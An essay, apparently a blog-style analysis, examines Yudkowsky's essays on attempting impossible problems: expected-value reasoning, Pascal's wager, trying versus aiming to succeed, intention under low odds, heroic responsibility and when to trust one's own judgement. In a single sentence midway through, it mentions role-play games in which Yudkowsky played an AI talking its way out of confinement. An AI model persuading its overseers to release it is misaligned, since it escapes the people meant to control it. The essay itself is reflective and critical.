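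Suppose that after two years four of the eventual five have such a result, and so do 19 of the other 95. Of the 23 people with a result, four will succeed (about 17 per cent). Of the 77 without one, only one will (1.3 per cent). If those 77 stop then, the whole group spends 269 years on four solutions, or about 67 years per solution. If everybody stays for the full five years, the group spends 500 years on five solutions, or 100 years per solution. A skill of losing hope would work in this way, saving a lot of time but occasionally losing a solution.

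Hamming had spent decades on a version of this comparison. He wanted to know what separated "those who do and those who might have done". Some of his friends at Bell Laboratories worked at least as hard as he did and had less to show for it. He thought they had put their effort in the wrong place. He also argued that luck could not explain people like Einstein and Shannon, who did important work several times. In the invented example, a person relying on luck alone would have a 1 in 400 chance of solving two problems out of two, so a second success is good evidence of ability. The evidence is weaker than that calculation implies, because a first success changes a person's chances of a second. Hamming himself thought that Clogston's first success had given him confidence and courage.

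### When a long shot is worth the years

The 100 people still spent their 500 years well if each solution was worth more than 100 years of the work they would otherwise have done. Economists and philosophers make this comparison using expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher has thirty years left to work. She could save 1,000 lives through ordinary medical work, or she could attempt a problem that looks impossible, with a 5 per cent chance of solving it and saving a million. The attempt would save 50,000 lives in expectation, fifty times as many as the medical work, so it is the better choice even though she will probably save nobody. It would remain the better choice as long as her chance of success was above 1 in 1,000.

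The probability in this calculation has to be the amount by which she raises the chance of success. If other people would solve the problem with a 20 per cent chance without her and a 21 per cent chance with her, she adds one percentage point, or 10,000 lives. Any expected harm from her attempt also has to be subtracted. If the attempt carries a 3 per cent risk of a disaster that kills a million people, the expected gain drops from 50,000 lives to 20,000. At a risk of 4.9 per cent, the attempt is no better than the medical work. This risk matters particularly in AI, since Yudkowsky believed that his own early designs would have been fatal if they had worked at all.

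The case for the long shot becomes much stronger, and too strong, when humanity's survival is at stake. If extinction would prevent the lives of 10^16 future people, a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting it is worth 10,000 lives in expectation, ten times as much as the medical career. But nobody can tell a chance of one in a trillion from a chance of one in a quintillion, or from none, so anyone who wants money or labour for a hopeless scheme could justify it by naming a large enough prize.

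The objection goes back to Blaise Pascal's argument for taking steps to believe in God, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*. In that argument, an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost, however small the chance of getting it. The same problem can arise with finite rewards. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson compared spending money to save one life from malaria for certain with spending it on research that had a 1 in 10^100 chance of creating an immense number of blissful lives. The research has the higher expected value if the number of lives is large enough. Wilkinson defended choosing by expected value in such cases but admitted that his own intuition was against it.

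Simply refusing such bets is harder than it sounds. Someone certain to live another 100 years may well trade them for a 99 per cent chance of 1,000 years. Suppose each further trade multiplies the years by ten and her chance of getting them by 0.99. Each trade looks as good as the one before, but after 2,750 of them she has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of living at all. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, showed that every theory has one of three unpleasant implications. The first, which they call recklessness, is that the final gamble is worth taking. The second, which they call timidity, is that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a very slight fall in the odds. The third is that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

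### "I don't multiply tiny probabilities by huge impacts"

Yudkowsky knew the difficulty because he had devised a famous version of it. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2007 post, a stranger demands five dollars and claims power over an astronomical number of lives. A common way to assign starting probabilities is to halve a claim's probability for each extra bit needed to state it, so a claim that takes 20 bits starts at about one in a million. But a few more symbols can increase the number of lives at stake by far more than this penalty reduces the probability. Yudkowsky said he had no satisfactory answer. In 2013, in *Pascal's Muggle*, he proposed a further penalty, based on an idea of Robin Hanson's, for claims that put one person in a position to affect very many others, but he still described the problem as wide open.

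Yudkowsky's defence of work on AI was that it didn't need an answer to Pascal's wager. In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (March 2009), he argued that Pascal's argument fails because the probability is minute and equally improbable gods would punish the same belief, not because the reward is large. He thought people who hear about a large reward recognise Pascal's wager and assume without checking that the probability must be tiny. He was defending a form of argument in that essay, and his examples were cryonics and the possibility that physics allows an infinite future, not AI.

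He applied it to AI four years later in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*. He wrote that people who stake their life plans on odds of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly fail, however large the prize. In his main example, from nuclear physics, Leo Szilard had seen that a chain reaction might make atomic weapons possible. Enrico Fermi dismissed this as a remote possibility, and when Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Yudkowsky argued instead that Fermi should have given a higher number, because no known fact of physics made a chain reaction unlikely.

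That may be a fair criticism of Fermi, but people remember Szilard because the chain reaction worked. Yudkowsky's general rule was to accept the apparent physical logic, on the grounds that appearances mislead only some of the time. To find out how often, someone would have to count the cases in which a scientist saw an alarming possibility that no known fact ruled out, and it never happened.

Yudkowsky also objected to placing Szilard in the class of people who think the fate of the world depends on them and assigning him their very low success rate. If no evidence could ever get a person out of such a class, nobody could notice a real emergency. But the class's success rate can be a starting point that evidence then changes. The person in the invented example starts at 5 per cent and moves to 17 or 1.3 per cent after two years, depending on the results.

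Yudkowsky discussed actual figures for AI in a 2013 comment thread, *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, a sentence he typed three times in capitals because he felt that nobody had listened when he used small letters. He said that he did not take up long-term projects on a chance as low as 1 in 2,000. Then he went through a talk that had estimated the value of his institute's work by multiplying four probabilities:

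| Step | Estimate in the talk | Yudkowsky's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody eventually builds AI | 80% | Seemed low |
| AI without safeguards kills us | 80% | The other 20% seemed a surprising piece of luck |
| People manage to build safeguards | 40% | "No comment" |
| Current work is the reason they manage | 30% | Arguably too low |

The product is 7.7 per cent, which the talk gave as 7. Yudkowsky did not necessarily accept the figure, but he said that sane people act on a 7 per cent chance of a large payoff whenever they start an internet company.

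The 40 per cent estimate most needed a comment, because it is the chance that people solve the problem that looked impossible. *On Doing the Impossible* gives no way to arrive at it. But Yudkowsky's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number. With the other three estimates unchanged, the chance of building safeguards would have to fall from 40 per cent to about 1 in 380 before the product of all four reached 1 in 2,000.

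His critic in the thread disputed the 30 per cent figure. He argued that the calculation was only meaningful to a donor if this figure was the chance that humanity survives if the donor funds this particular organisation and dies otherwise, and he thought that chance must be very low. If it is 1 per cent, the product falls to about 1 in 390. If it is 0.1 per cent, the product is about 1 in 3,900, which is below the odds at which Yudkowsky said he would not start.

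Yudkowsky had already argued, in the comment his critic was replying to, that one should judge the whole effort. Each added dollar only slightly raises the chance of success of a large project that either succeeds or fails, and that doesn't make the project a Pascal's wager. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports him with the example of voting. A single vote may have a one-in-a-million chance of deciding an election, yet few people think it absurd to vote for the good of the country. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, on the same forum, concedes that some people have defended work on the distant future with chances as small as one in a sextillion, and calls them very silly.

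The voting example works less well for careers. If an effort with a 7.7 per cent chance of success needs 1,000 people for their whole working lives, each of them adds on average about 1 in 13,000, which is worse than the odds Yudkowsky said would doom anyone who planned a life around them. All 1,000 could stay away for that reason, and humanity would lose the 7.7 per cent chance. But each of them would be giving up a working life, while a voter gives up only an hour. The arithmetic can justify that sacrifice if enough lives are at stake, but only because the size of the stakes makes up for the small probability.

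Yudkowsky also assumed that better odds are always available. He wrote that if one project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, there should be another with a larger chance, and he added in the comment thread that if there isn't, you ought to create one. That is odd advice from someone who had argued that the universe guarantees nothing, because the problems that matter most might all be ones where nobody has a good chance.

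Yudkowsky seems to have felt some of this himself. In a reply, evidently his, under *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, he wrote that a 10 per cent chance was much too high to leave out of a major strategic calculation, but that he would be uncomfortable building his life around it. He said that if an asteroid had a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity and nobody was doing anything about it, he would keep working on Friendly AI and scream about the asteroid on the side.

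## Aiming to succeed instead of having tried

Someone who takes on a problem that looks impossible can aim to solve it or aim to make a good attempt. In *Trying to Try*, Yudkowsky argued against aiming to make a good attempt, because people can do that without getting anywhere near a solution. It sounds like the more sensible aim because nobody can promise to succeed.

Yudkowsky began with Yoda's advice to Luke Skywalker in Star Wars: "Do, or do not. There is no try." He had once thought this stupid, because no plan is certain to work and nobody can win just by choosing to. He changed his mind by thinking about what people mean when they set a goal. A woman who says she is going to flip a switch means that she will make a plan to flip it and carry the plan out. Everybody understands that the plan might fail, but her goal is still a flipped switch. If her goal is only to try, she reaches it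 as soon as she has a plan that might work, even if the switch never gets flipped.

Yudkowsky thought that a self-modifying AI should act the same way whether its goal was to succeed or to maximise its chance of success, because it would keep looking for the plan most likely to work. People stop looking much sooner. Almost any plan lets them believe they have maximised their chances, and if they doubt it, they can compare the plan with a worse one they make up. They also count only the money and time they can easily spare. Yudkowsky's example was a person who wants to try to make a million dollars and spends the one dollar he has left after lunch on a lottery ticket. He will almost certainly lose, but he can believe he did his best because he spent all the money he had left.

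Someone who aims only to have tried has the defence "I did my best" ready before starting. Yudkowsky wanted people to ask what needs to be done before they ask what they can do. If a project needs three times someone's life savings, the money in their pocket won't help, however willingly they give it.

He ended the essay by declaring that there is no best, which goes too far. Suppose a surgeon performs an operation that only one patient in ten survives, even with perfect surgery. If the patient dies, the surgeon's colleagues should ask whether she chose the right procedure and carried it out well. "I did my best" may then be a fair verdict. (Yudkowsky's later idea of heroic responsibility is stricter about such verdicts.) But if she aims from the start to be able to say it, she may choose a standard procedure that nobody can criticise over an unusual one that gives the patient a better chance.

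### Things that are only worth a try

Several readers thought trying was often the right thing to do. One wrote that if he worked hard enough to understand all of Yudkowsky's posts, he would probably lose his job. Another told him that he was putting in the optimal amount of effort, which is different from trying to convince himself that he was doing his best. Stuart Armstrong, later an AI safety researcher, had tried being a historian and failed, then tried being a mathematician and succeeded. He could have given up sleep to become a historian, but he thought that would have been dumb. He learned from the two attempts where to put his effort, much as someone can learn from a limited search for a line of attack whether to spend years on a problem.

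Alan Crowe, an engineer, tried things to learn from them. If his second rocket blew up like his first, he would at least have set up a receiver to record what went wrong. He worried that Yudkowsky was missing this use of failure. Somebody who says he isn't ready to write the code for an AI can't succeed or fail at it, so he learns nothing.

Yudkowsky's reason for not writing code was that a failed AI might leave nobody alive to learn from the failure. That is a good reason not to run a powerful AI, but people can fail safely on paper by writing down a proposed design or proof and asking a hostile critic to find the mistake. Waiting to do even that until success is certain is another way of avoiding failure.

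People also say they will "try" out of politeness because, as one commenter pointed out, anyone who announces that they will achieve something worthwhile seems to claim to be better than everyone around them. They risk forgetting that they were only being polite.

### Five minutes in the swamp

*Use the Try Harder, Luke* is about people who give up before they have made a decent attempt. In *The Empire Strikes Back*, Luke tries to lift his spaceship out of a swamp with the Force, a power that lets him move things with his mind. The ship rises a little and sinks back. Luke says it is too big and walks away.

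Yudkowsky invented an on-set argument between the actor, Mark Hamill, and the film-maker, George Lucas. Hamill protests that the ship had already started to move, and that a teacher with eight hundred years' experience has just told Luke it can be done. He adds that if Luke gives up, he will spend the rest of his life on a miserable planet. Hamill asks for a cut to "one month later", with Luke still straining, then asks that Luke try for a single night, and finally for just five minutes. Lucas refuses and says the audience won't notice anything odd, because people wouldn't try for five minutes even if the fate of humanity depended on it. One reader thought the conversation was real and was impressed by the actor's reasoning.

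Another reader defended Luke by comparing the task to lifting the ship with his arms. The end with air in it might have risen slightly, but even if the best weightlifting coach had then told Luke he could lift the whole ship, he could reasonably have doubted it and worried about hurting his back. This is a fair point about how far to trust an expert, but nothing in the film suggests that a second attempt with the Force would injure Luke. Even a small chance of success justifies another five-minute attempt when the consequences of failure would last a lifetime.

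Armstrong thought Luke should have told Yoda that he would try the Force, then a lever, then a crane, and then look for another way off the planet. Someone replied that this would have saved Luke's ship but taught him nothing about the Force, and evil would have ruled the galaxy. Both plans aim at success, so telling Luke to succeed is little help until he knows whether he needs a ship or needs to learn the Force. Friendly AI has the same difficulty, since Yudkowsky's readers were still asking him to define it.

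A third commenter wrote a parody about two aliens. Phlix wants to reach the stars with a machine that increases its speed by 10 per cent every second. Starting at 10 kilometres an hour, it would pass the speed of light in a little over three minutes. Claz suggests that they first work out a theory of energy and motion to see whether the machine is possible. Phlix refuses because he would have to admit he might fail, and then he might give up too soon. The commenter was mocking Yudkowsky's ideas about self-improving AI, but the parody also shows a real danger of telling people not to give up, which is that they may stop looking at the evidence against their plan. Six days later, Yudkowsky answered by telling readers to keep that evidence in view the whole time.

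### Four levels of effort

In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, Yudkowsky ranked four attitudes to a hard problem, using Japanese phrases for the two lowest. One of these, *tsuyoku naritai* ("I want to become stronger"), means doing better than one's past failures instead of just confessing them. It gets people to ask how, specifically, they could do better next time, and Yudkowsky thought this question already ties them to the problem. But steady improvement may take too long, and some problems allow only one attempt.

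*Isshokenmei* means making a desperate effort, as if one's life were at stake. The word first referred to the loyalty a samurai gave in return for his position. Such an effort can get more out of the methods a person already knows. But a problem looks impossible when none of those methods leads to a solution, and working harder on them only reveals sooner that they fail.

One commenter said that Japanese children hear the word constantly from nursery school on. In his experience, a parent who says it before a test means little more than "try your best". If so, the word Yudkowsky used for going beyond one's best has come to mean much the same as the phrase he warned against.

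In 2018, the blogger alkjash wrote a thirty-day course in practical rationality. *Day 12* turned these essays into an exercise called a Yoda Timer, in which a person sets a five-minute timer and tries to finish a task before it runs out. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning in the San Francisco Bay Area, calls the exercise a Resolve Cycle. Alkjash doubted that he had ever made an extraordinary effort and suggested that making desperate efforts all the time might be enough.

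alkjash's best story comes from a 2011 mathematics contest in which teams of four to six students had 80 minutes to answer 36 questions. He and four other older students each took the same test alone, without scratch paper, and each easily beat every team. He later practised with half the usual time and won the harder version of the contest twice. But the 2011 contest was meant for younger and less experienced students, so his result there may owe more to his ability than to the pressure. The contest questions also had known answers, unlike the problem of Friendly AI.

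Yudkowsky wrote in *Make an Extraordinary Effort* that almost anyone can summon the willpower to lift more than usual for thirty seconds, but that lifting a truck takes an extraordinary effort and unfamiliar methods. As evidence that hard work is not enough, he said that Japanese students were more studious than American ones, yet Japanese science was not ahead. He credited Americans' greater willingness to leave the herd. This is weak evidence, because the two countries differ in many other ways and the United States has more than twice as many people. One reader replied that Japan was well ahead in patents per person.

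Even an extraordinary effort can be aimed at having tried rather than at succeeding. Yudkowsky imagined someone who leaves his comfort zone, brainstorms for five minutes, comes up with wacky ideas, finds that none is good enough and stops, having met his goal of being creative. At the highest level, a person aims to solve the problem and doesn't consider himself finished until he has. Yudkowsky's main example was a series of role-playing games in which he played an AI that had to talk its way out of confinement.

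A person who intends to solve a problem may find that steady improvement or ordinary hard work is enough, so the four levels don't form a strict hierarchy. Yudkowsky allowed for this by saying that people could take an easy shortcut if one really existed. The top level differs from the others in how the person decides whether to stop.

### Unusual methods and other people

Yudkowsky considered extraordinary effort more dangerous than desperate effort. Someone who strains to lift a heavy weight may tear a muscle, but someone who tries a clever new way to lift a truck may blow it up and kill bystanders. He made the same comparison in business. A desperate owner works furiously to make a profit before the firm goes bankrupt, while an embezzler may go to extraordinary lengths to make a profit because otherwise someone will discover the theft.

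Yudkowsky also told a story about a friend of his younger brother who wanted to change the rules of a game because ordinary rules were boring. Yudkowsky told him not to break rules for the sake of it. If he broke them only when he had "an overwhelmingly good reason", he would still have more than enough trouble to last him his whole life.

This is good advice for a boy who is bored, but it does much less to restrain someone who believes humanity will die out if he fails, because he has an overwhelmingly good reason to do almost anything. The embezzler probably thinks he has one too. Both need someone else to judge their reasons, preferably someone willing to say no.

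Yudkowsky didn't want people to be unusual more often than necessary, because the risks add up. If each departure from normal practice has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrecking a project, a project with ten departures has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving them. But he thought people ignored the downsides of staying ordinary. Some told him that work on Friendly AI was futile because profit-seeking companies or the military would build the first AIs. He replied that if he believed this, he would try to change it. He hoped for a small, privately funded project.

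Some people told Yudkowsky to get a doctorate and publish ordinary papers before expecting anyone to listen. He estimated that this would take ten years or more, and asked whether humanity could survive if everyone did everything the normal way. A reader answered that he could skip the degrees by publishing several respected papers in leading journals, even on unusual subjects. Yudkowsky had compared his own path only with the most conventional one, and had left out paths that were also unusual but easier for outsiders to check.

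One commenter asked how taking risks with strange methods fits with the need to get Friendly AI right the first time. The two are compatible if they apply to different parts of the work. A researcher can try strange ideas while looking for a theory, because a bad idea in a notebook harms nobody, but she should be very conservative about what she runs on a computer, where a failure could harm everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky's rule of waiting until he positively knew that it was safe has this effect, but *Make an Extraordinary Effort* does not spell out the distinction.

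### Intending to do what will probably fail

The instructions in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* seem to contradict one another. Readers must intend to solve the problem while keeping in mind every reason they can't, or they will seize on a false solution. They must not raise their estimated chance of success by even "one iota" above what they honestly think it is, but they also must not believe that they will fail, or they will settle for having tried.

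Suppose a researcher thinks she has a 4 per cent chance of solving a problem if she aims to solve it, and a 0.5 per cent chance if she aims only to have tried. Before she decides, she is equally likely to do either, so her estimate is 2.25 per cent. Once she commits to solving it, the estimate rises to 4 per cent. Her commitment is new evidence about how she will work, so she can raise the estimate without lying to herself. But she still has a 96 per cent chance of failing, and it isn't obvious that anyone can intend to do something they expect to fail at.

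The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks people can intend to do things without believing they will succeed. *Velleman on Intention*, a set of lecture notes (Holton, 2009), includes two of Bratman's examples. A man may intend to clear a fallen tree from his drive this morning while doubting that he can move it, and arrange for a firm to come in the afternoon if he fails. He may also intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home, knowing that he might absent-mindedly ride past it.

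Holton saw a problem with this view. Intentions help people coordinate. If a mother intends to collect the children from school, the father can make other plans, but only because both expect her to do it. If intending something doesn't usually involve believing it will happen, it is hard to explain why people can rely on intentions, or why it is irrational to intend two things that can't both happen.

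Nick Tarleton had raised a similar worry under *Trying to Try*. Saying "I will do X" without a high chance of success felt dishonest to him, since it would turn out to have been a lie if he failed, though he wondered whether this was just "nerdish literalism". Another commenter suggested that Yudkowsky should promise only to find out whether Friendly AI was possible and, if it was, to build it. More simply, the man with the tree can intend to clear the drive and still tell his family that he probably won't manage it and book the firm. A researcher can likewise intend to solve a problem while telling her colleagues not to count on it.

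Berislav Marušić, another philosopher, defends the view that intending to do something includes believing that one will do it. He still thinks it can be rational to attempt difficult things. A woman who decides to quit smoking knows that most people who try start again. But whether she smokes is up to her, so she may settle the question by deciding what to do, and need not predict her own behavior from how often others fail.

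Marušić's defence works better for smoking than for Friendly AI, because a smoker can refuse the next cigarette, but no amount of resolve will let a researcher find a proof that doesn't exist. If Marušić is right and the researcher honestly puts her chance of success at 4 per cent, then strictly speaking she can intend only to work on the problem, which sounds like the aim Yudkowsky was attacking.

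The two aims would still lead her to act differently. A person who aims to have tried stops when she runs out of ideas, while a person who aims at a solution asks why all the ideas failed and uses the answer to look for more. Yudkowsky thought that people who can state exactly why something is impossible are often close to a solution. The researcher can use his standard to decide when to stop, whatever she believes about her chances and whether or not philosophers agree to call her state of mind an intention.

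She also doesn't have to commit fully to any one method. Holton has argued that someone with two competing plans for the same end has only a partial intention towards each. A man with a tree blocking his drive, for example, might plan to lever it aside, and to saw it up if the lever doesn't work. McGinn, in *Degrees of Intention*, pointed to a stubborn intuition that intentions don't come in degrees, and asked what a lukewarm one would feel like. But the man can be entirely determined to clear his drive without being much attached to the lever. Someone with the same attitude to an impossible problem is less likely to seize on a bad solution.

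The instruction not to believe in failure makes more sense on the account of belief in *Intention as a Model for Belief* (Holton, 2014), which describes beliefs as stable, all-or-nothing states that let people with limited minds plan and coordinate. Someone who believes in this sense that they will fail treats the matter as settled and plans accordingly. The researcher can give failure a 96 per cent chance without doing that, just as a man with a lottery ticket knows it will almost certainly lose but keeps it until the draw. On this reading, Yudkowsky's instructions are consistent.

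They are consistent, but that doesn't make them easy to follow for years. According to Ginet's review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton treats a resolution as a special sort of intention that people form to hold out against a later wish to give up. A good resolution should survive tiredness and fear, but not strong evidence that the problem has no solution. It can be hard for people to tell whether they are looking at the evidence or are just tired.

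### Does it help to believe in a solution?

Yudkowsky thought false confidence would accomplish nothing. Gwern's *On Really Trying* collects stories that suggest otherwise. In 1939 the student George Dantzig arrived late for a statistics class at Berkeley and copied down two famous unsolved problems from the blackboard, assuming they were homework. He found them a little harder than usual, solved them, and apologised for taking so long.

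Gwern's other examples include three players of the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man who had almost given up looking for a safe place to pause in its fourth maze. A friend told them that other players had already done a trick there that required one. They searched for five days straight and found the place, then learned that the friend had misspoken and nobody had done the trick before. Gwern also found that he worked much better on logic puzzles when he knew an answer existed.

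Like most advice on perseverance, these stories leave out the people who failed. They also concern belief that a solution exists, which is different from believing that you will find it. Another of Gwern's examples, by contrast, suggests that believing a problem is impossible doesn't stop everyone from working on it properly. Whitfield Diffie was convinced that two people who had never met could not communicate securely over an open channel, and he persuaded someone else of it. Then he went back to thinking about the problem, and he and Martin Hellman became famous for solving it.

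Yudkowsky's insistence on remembering why a problem is hard suits Friendly AI better than it suits mathematics homework. Dantzig's ignorance was safe because his professor could check the proofs, and an error would have lost him only a few days' work. Nobody has a comparable way to check that an AI far more capable than humans will stay friendly, and a person who thinks the problem is easy may accept a false solution that kills people.

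Seventeen years later, in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky (2025) gave a small example of how he separates plans from predictions. He can sometimes get himself out of bed by putting an image of getting up into his plan for the next few seconds and letting his body carry it out. The image feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, so he doesn't have to persuade himself that he is likely to get up. He doubted that many readers would recognise this. The method may well work for getting out of bed, which he can do whenever he likes, but someone facing an unsolved problem can only plan the next piece of work this way, not the solution.

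### The probability Yudkowsky would not give

People asked Yudkowsky how likely it was that humanity would survive, that anyone could build a Friendly AI, or that he himself could. In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* he said he didn't know how to answer. He thought the chance was obviously not zero, but it depended so heavily on his own choices and on things he didn't know about that any estimate would be "wildly unstable". He suggested that someone in his position might be justified in refusing to use probabilities.

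This was strange, because Yudkowsky had been teaching his readers to express their uncertainty as probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule. On that view, someone who knows little should choose an estimate that new evidence can easily move. Suppose a coin may have any bias, and all biases are equally likely. The chance of heads on the first toss is a half, but if it comes up heads, the chance of heads on the next toss rises to two thirds. A coin that has already given 1,000 heads in 2,000 tosses also has about a half chance of heads, but one more toss hardly changes that estimate. We can still give an estimate for the untested coin, though it is far less stable.

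Yudkowsky could have estimated his own chance of success in the same way. If he thought Friendly AI was equally likely to be within his reach, giving him a 20 per cent chance, or almost out of reach, giving him a 0.1 per cent chance, his estimate would have been about 10 per cent. Years of work might later have moved that estimate close to 20 per cent or zero, but in 2008 it would still have been about 10 per cent.

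His point about choices is stronger, since some decision theorists think that people can't sensibly assign probabilities to their own actions while still deciding between them. But he could have estimated his chance of success for each choice, such as working alone or hiring ten researchers, and he needed to compare those chances anyway to choose. One commenter thought that when the details of a case are this uncertain, people should look at how often similar attempts have succeeded, which would have given Yudkowsky a starting estimate.

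Holton's work offers Yudkowsky a more radical defence, because Holton doubts that people have degrees of belief of the standard kind. If Holton is right, Yudkowsky was accurately reporting that he had no number in his head. But he could hardly use this defence without giving up much of what he had taught about reasoning. His conduct also implied a rough estimate, because if he was already refusing long-term projects with odds of 1 in 2,000, as he later said he did, he must have thought his chances were better than that.

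Yudkowsky was reasonable not to give a precise figure for the chance of success, but he should still have given readers a range, particularly those he was asking for money or years of work. A range would also have helped him decide when to stop, because people can't easily notice that an estimate has fallen if they never wrote it down.

### The cost of the tension

Yudkowsky wrote that seeing the full impossibility of a problem while intending to solve it creates "an awful tension". People escape this tension by accepting a poor solution, having faith that they will win, or deciding that they will lose. They can even take comfort in being sure that the outcome is uncertain, because then they can be satisfied with having taken a chance. He wanted readers to reject all of these escapes.

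One commenter replied that the tension made his brain seize up and start panicking, and he asked how to calm down enough to think clearly. Another reader seconded the question. This is a serious objection even if Yudkowsky was right about everything else, because people who panic tend to fall back on familiar methods or stop working, which the tension was meant to prevent.

In the essay, Yudkowsky gives people permission to reduce the tension but no method for doing so. He wrote that anyone who can make the effort easier on himself should, and that there is nothing heroic about making an effort more heroic than it has to be. His advice to save the impossible for very special occasions doesn't help much either, because his main example of an impossible problem was Friendly AI, which he expected to take many years. Someone who takes it up as a career could be attempting the impossible until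 retirement.

Some readers tried to produce the tension deliberately. One commenter on alkjash's post about five-minute timers described walking home with a technical problem he had been thinking about idly for two hours. He told himself to find a workable solution in five minutes "or someone you care about dies", and he had a good answer within two minutes. He warned others not to copy him if they thought it might harm them. The earlier thinking may have produced much of the answer. Nobody could safely use such a threat every day for thirty years.

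A calmer method is to keep the goal without focusing on it. *there is no try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes its writer's practice of sometimes refusing, for a few weeks, to use the word "try" about himself. Instead of saying that he is trying to solve a mathematics problem, he says that he is pursuing one promising line of inquiry, has two more to follow if it leads nowhere, and will ask for help if all three fail. Andy Matuschak, who designs software for learning, recorded similar advice from Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's later co-author. Soares thought that really trying to do something hard feels like solving small and perhaps mundane subproblems, with the ambitious goal in the background. Footballers run for miles during a match and find it much easier than people who set out to run the same distance, because they are thinking about the game.

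This would probably help the reader who panicked, since the next subproblem is rarely terrifying, though the only evidence for it is that some people have found it useful. It also has a risk that Yudkowsky would have recognised. Someone who spends every day on small problems may gradually choose the ones she can solve, and after five years have a long list of solutions that don't add up to what she wanted. She needs to stop now and then and ask whether solving all the small problems would solve the big one.

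## Does responsibility for the outcome encourage grandiosity?

In his 2008 essays, Yudkowsky told readers how to approach a hard problem but said little about their responsibility if someone else was in charge of it. He addressed this in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel published online in instalments between 2010 and 2015. In the novel, Harry's adoptive father is a scientist, and Harry brings scientific habits to a school of magic.

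In chapter 75, Harry tells his friend Hermione, who has been fighting the school's bullies, that her job doesn't end when she reports them to Professor McGonagall. Whatever happens, he says, "it's always your fault". He won't accept as an excuse that she followed the school rules, that somebody else was in charge, or that she tried her best. He says she has to do whatever it takes to protect the other girls permanently. *Heroic Responsibility*, a reference page on LessWrong, reproduces the speech, which gave the idea its name.

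The remark about trying your best repeats *Trying to Try*, but the other two excuses are new. Suppose a surgeon reports a faulty machine to the hospital's manager, who does nothing, and the fault later kills one of her patients. By Harry's standard, she should have kept pressing until somebody fixed the machine.

Harry gives his reason in chapter 90, after Hermione has been killed. He tells McGonagall that when you analyse a failure, it is pointless to blame any part of the system you can't change, and that assigning blame can change only your own actions. This is a good way to plan, but a bad way to decide who was at fault. The surgeon may well learn something by asking what else she could have done about the machine, but the manager was still to blame.

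Harry's kind of responsibility also isn't divided among people. If three people could each have prevented an accident with one phone call, each can truthfully say the accident happened because they didn't call. So a person can take full responsibility for an outcome without thinking they matter more than anybody else.

Harry is also a flawed fictional character. According to one reader, Yudkowsky often said that he would vouch only for the novel's claims about science and rationality, and for the words of Godric Gryffindor. LessWrong's reference page nevertheless presents Harry's idea as a definition, the responsibility to get the job done "no matter what".

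Critics say that feeling responsible for the outcome encourages people to overrate their ability, overrate their importance, and override others. These don't always go together. An official who thinks she is ordinary may still hide a report from her minister because she believes nobody else can prevent a disaster, and a brilliant researcher may overrate her ability without ever overriding anyone.

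### When to trust your own judgement

Yudkowsky's main defence of acting without credentials is *Inadequate Equilibria*, a short book published in November 2017. In it, he argued against what he called modest epistemology, the view that people should rarely trust their own judgement over that of experts or the majority.

The case for modesty is strong. Most people who think they have found a mistake that a whole profession missed are wrong, and they usually feel as sure as the few who are right. Groups can also be much more accurate than their members. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time would do better to always adopt the majority's answer than to rely on her own.

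That calculation fails if the 101 people all copied the same textbook, in which case the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky made the more specific objection that in some institutions nobody has both a reason to find the right answer and the power to act on it. The people who decide may gain nothing from deciding well, be unable to tell good advice from bad, or be stuck in a system that none of them can improve alone. Stock markets are different because anyone who knows better than the market can make money by trading, which corrects the price.

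One of his main examples was the Bank of Japan. He agreed with several economists who thought that the bank was creating too little money and that this was costing Japan trillions of dollars. The bank changed course in 2013, and he took Japan's better growth afterwards as support. His other main example was his wife's winter depression. The usual light boxes had not helped, so he spent about $600 to fill their home with far more light, and it seemed to work. He could not find a study that had tried this.

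Neither case proves much on its own, because many other things affect a country's growth and one patient's recovery may have other causes. Yudkowsky also chose both examples after he knew how they turned out. But the lights show why it can make sense to act on a belief that is probably false. If they had failed, the couple would have lost $600 and learned that the lights didn't help.

*Hero Licensing*, a dialogue that Yudkowsky published the same month, is about the Harry Potter novel. A character called Pat Modesto is appalled that Yudkowsky, with no record as a novelist, expects his story to do exceptionally well. Yudkowsky thought Pat was really objecting to someone attempting something above his status, as though people needed a licence to attempt anything important. He also pointed out that Pat could reach almost any estimate of his chances by choosing whom to compare him with, such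 as the hundreds of thousands of people who write Harry Potter stories or the far fewer who already had a large readership for their essays.

The novel became extremely popular, which is some evidence that he had judged his own writing well, but very little evidence about his judgement of AI. He also had two advantages as a novelist that he lacked in his work on Friendly AI: readers told him within days what they thought of each chapter, and a bad chapter would have hurt nobody.

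People who want to know whether to trust their judgement against the experts need a record of every time they have disagreed with them, written down before anyone knows the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders who disagree with specialists are right one time in ten. A woman records 20 such disagreements and is right in eight. If we count the general rate as ten earlier cases with one success, the combined rate is nine out of 30, or 30 per cent. That is three times the usual rate, but she should still expect to be wrong next time. A 30 per cent chance of being right is plenty for buying light bulbs but far too low for switching on an AI that will kill everyone if she is wrong.

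The record should come from the field in question or a similar one. She should also be able to explain, in a way others can check, why the specialists missed what she saw. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false, had reasons others could check. The warning system was new, it showed only a handful of missiles when a real first strike would have used hundreds, and ground radar had not confirmed them.

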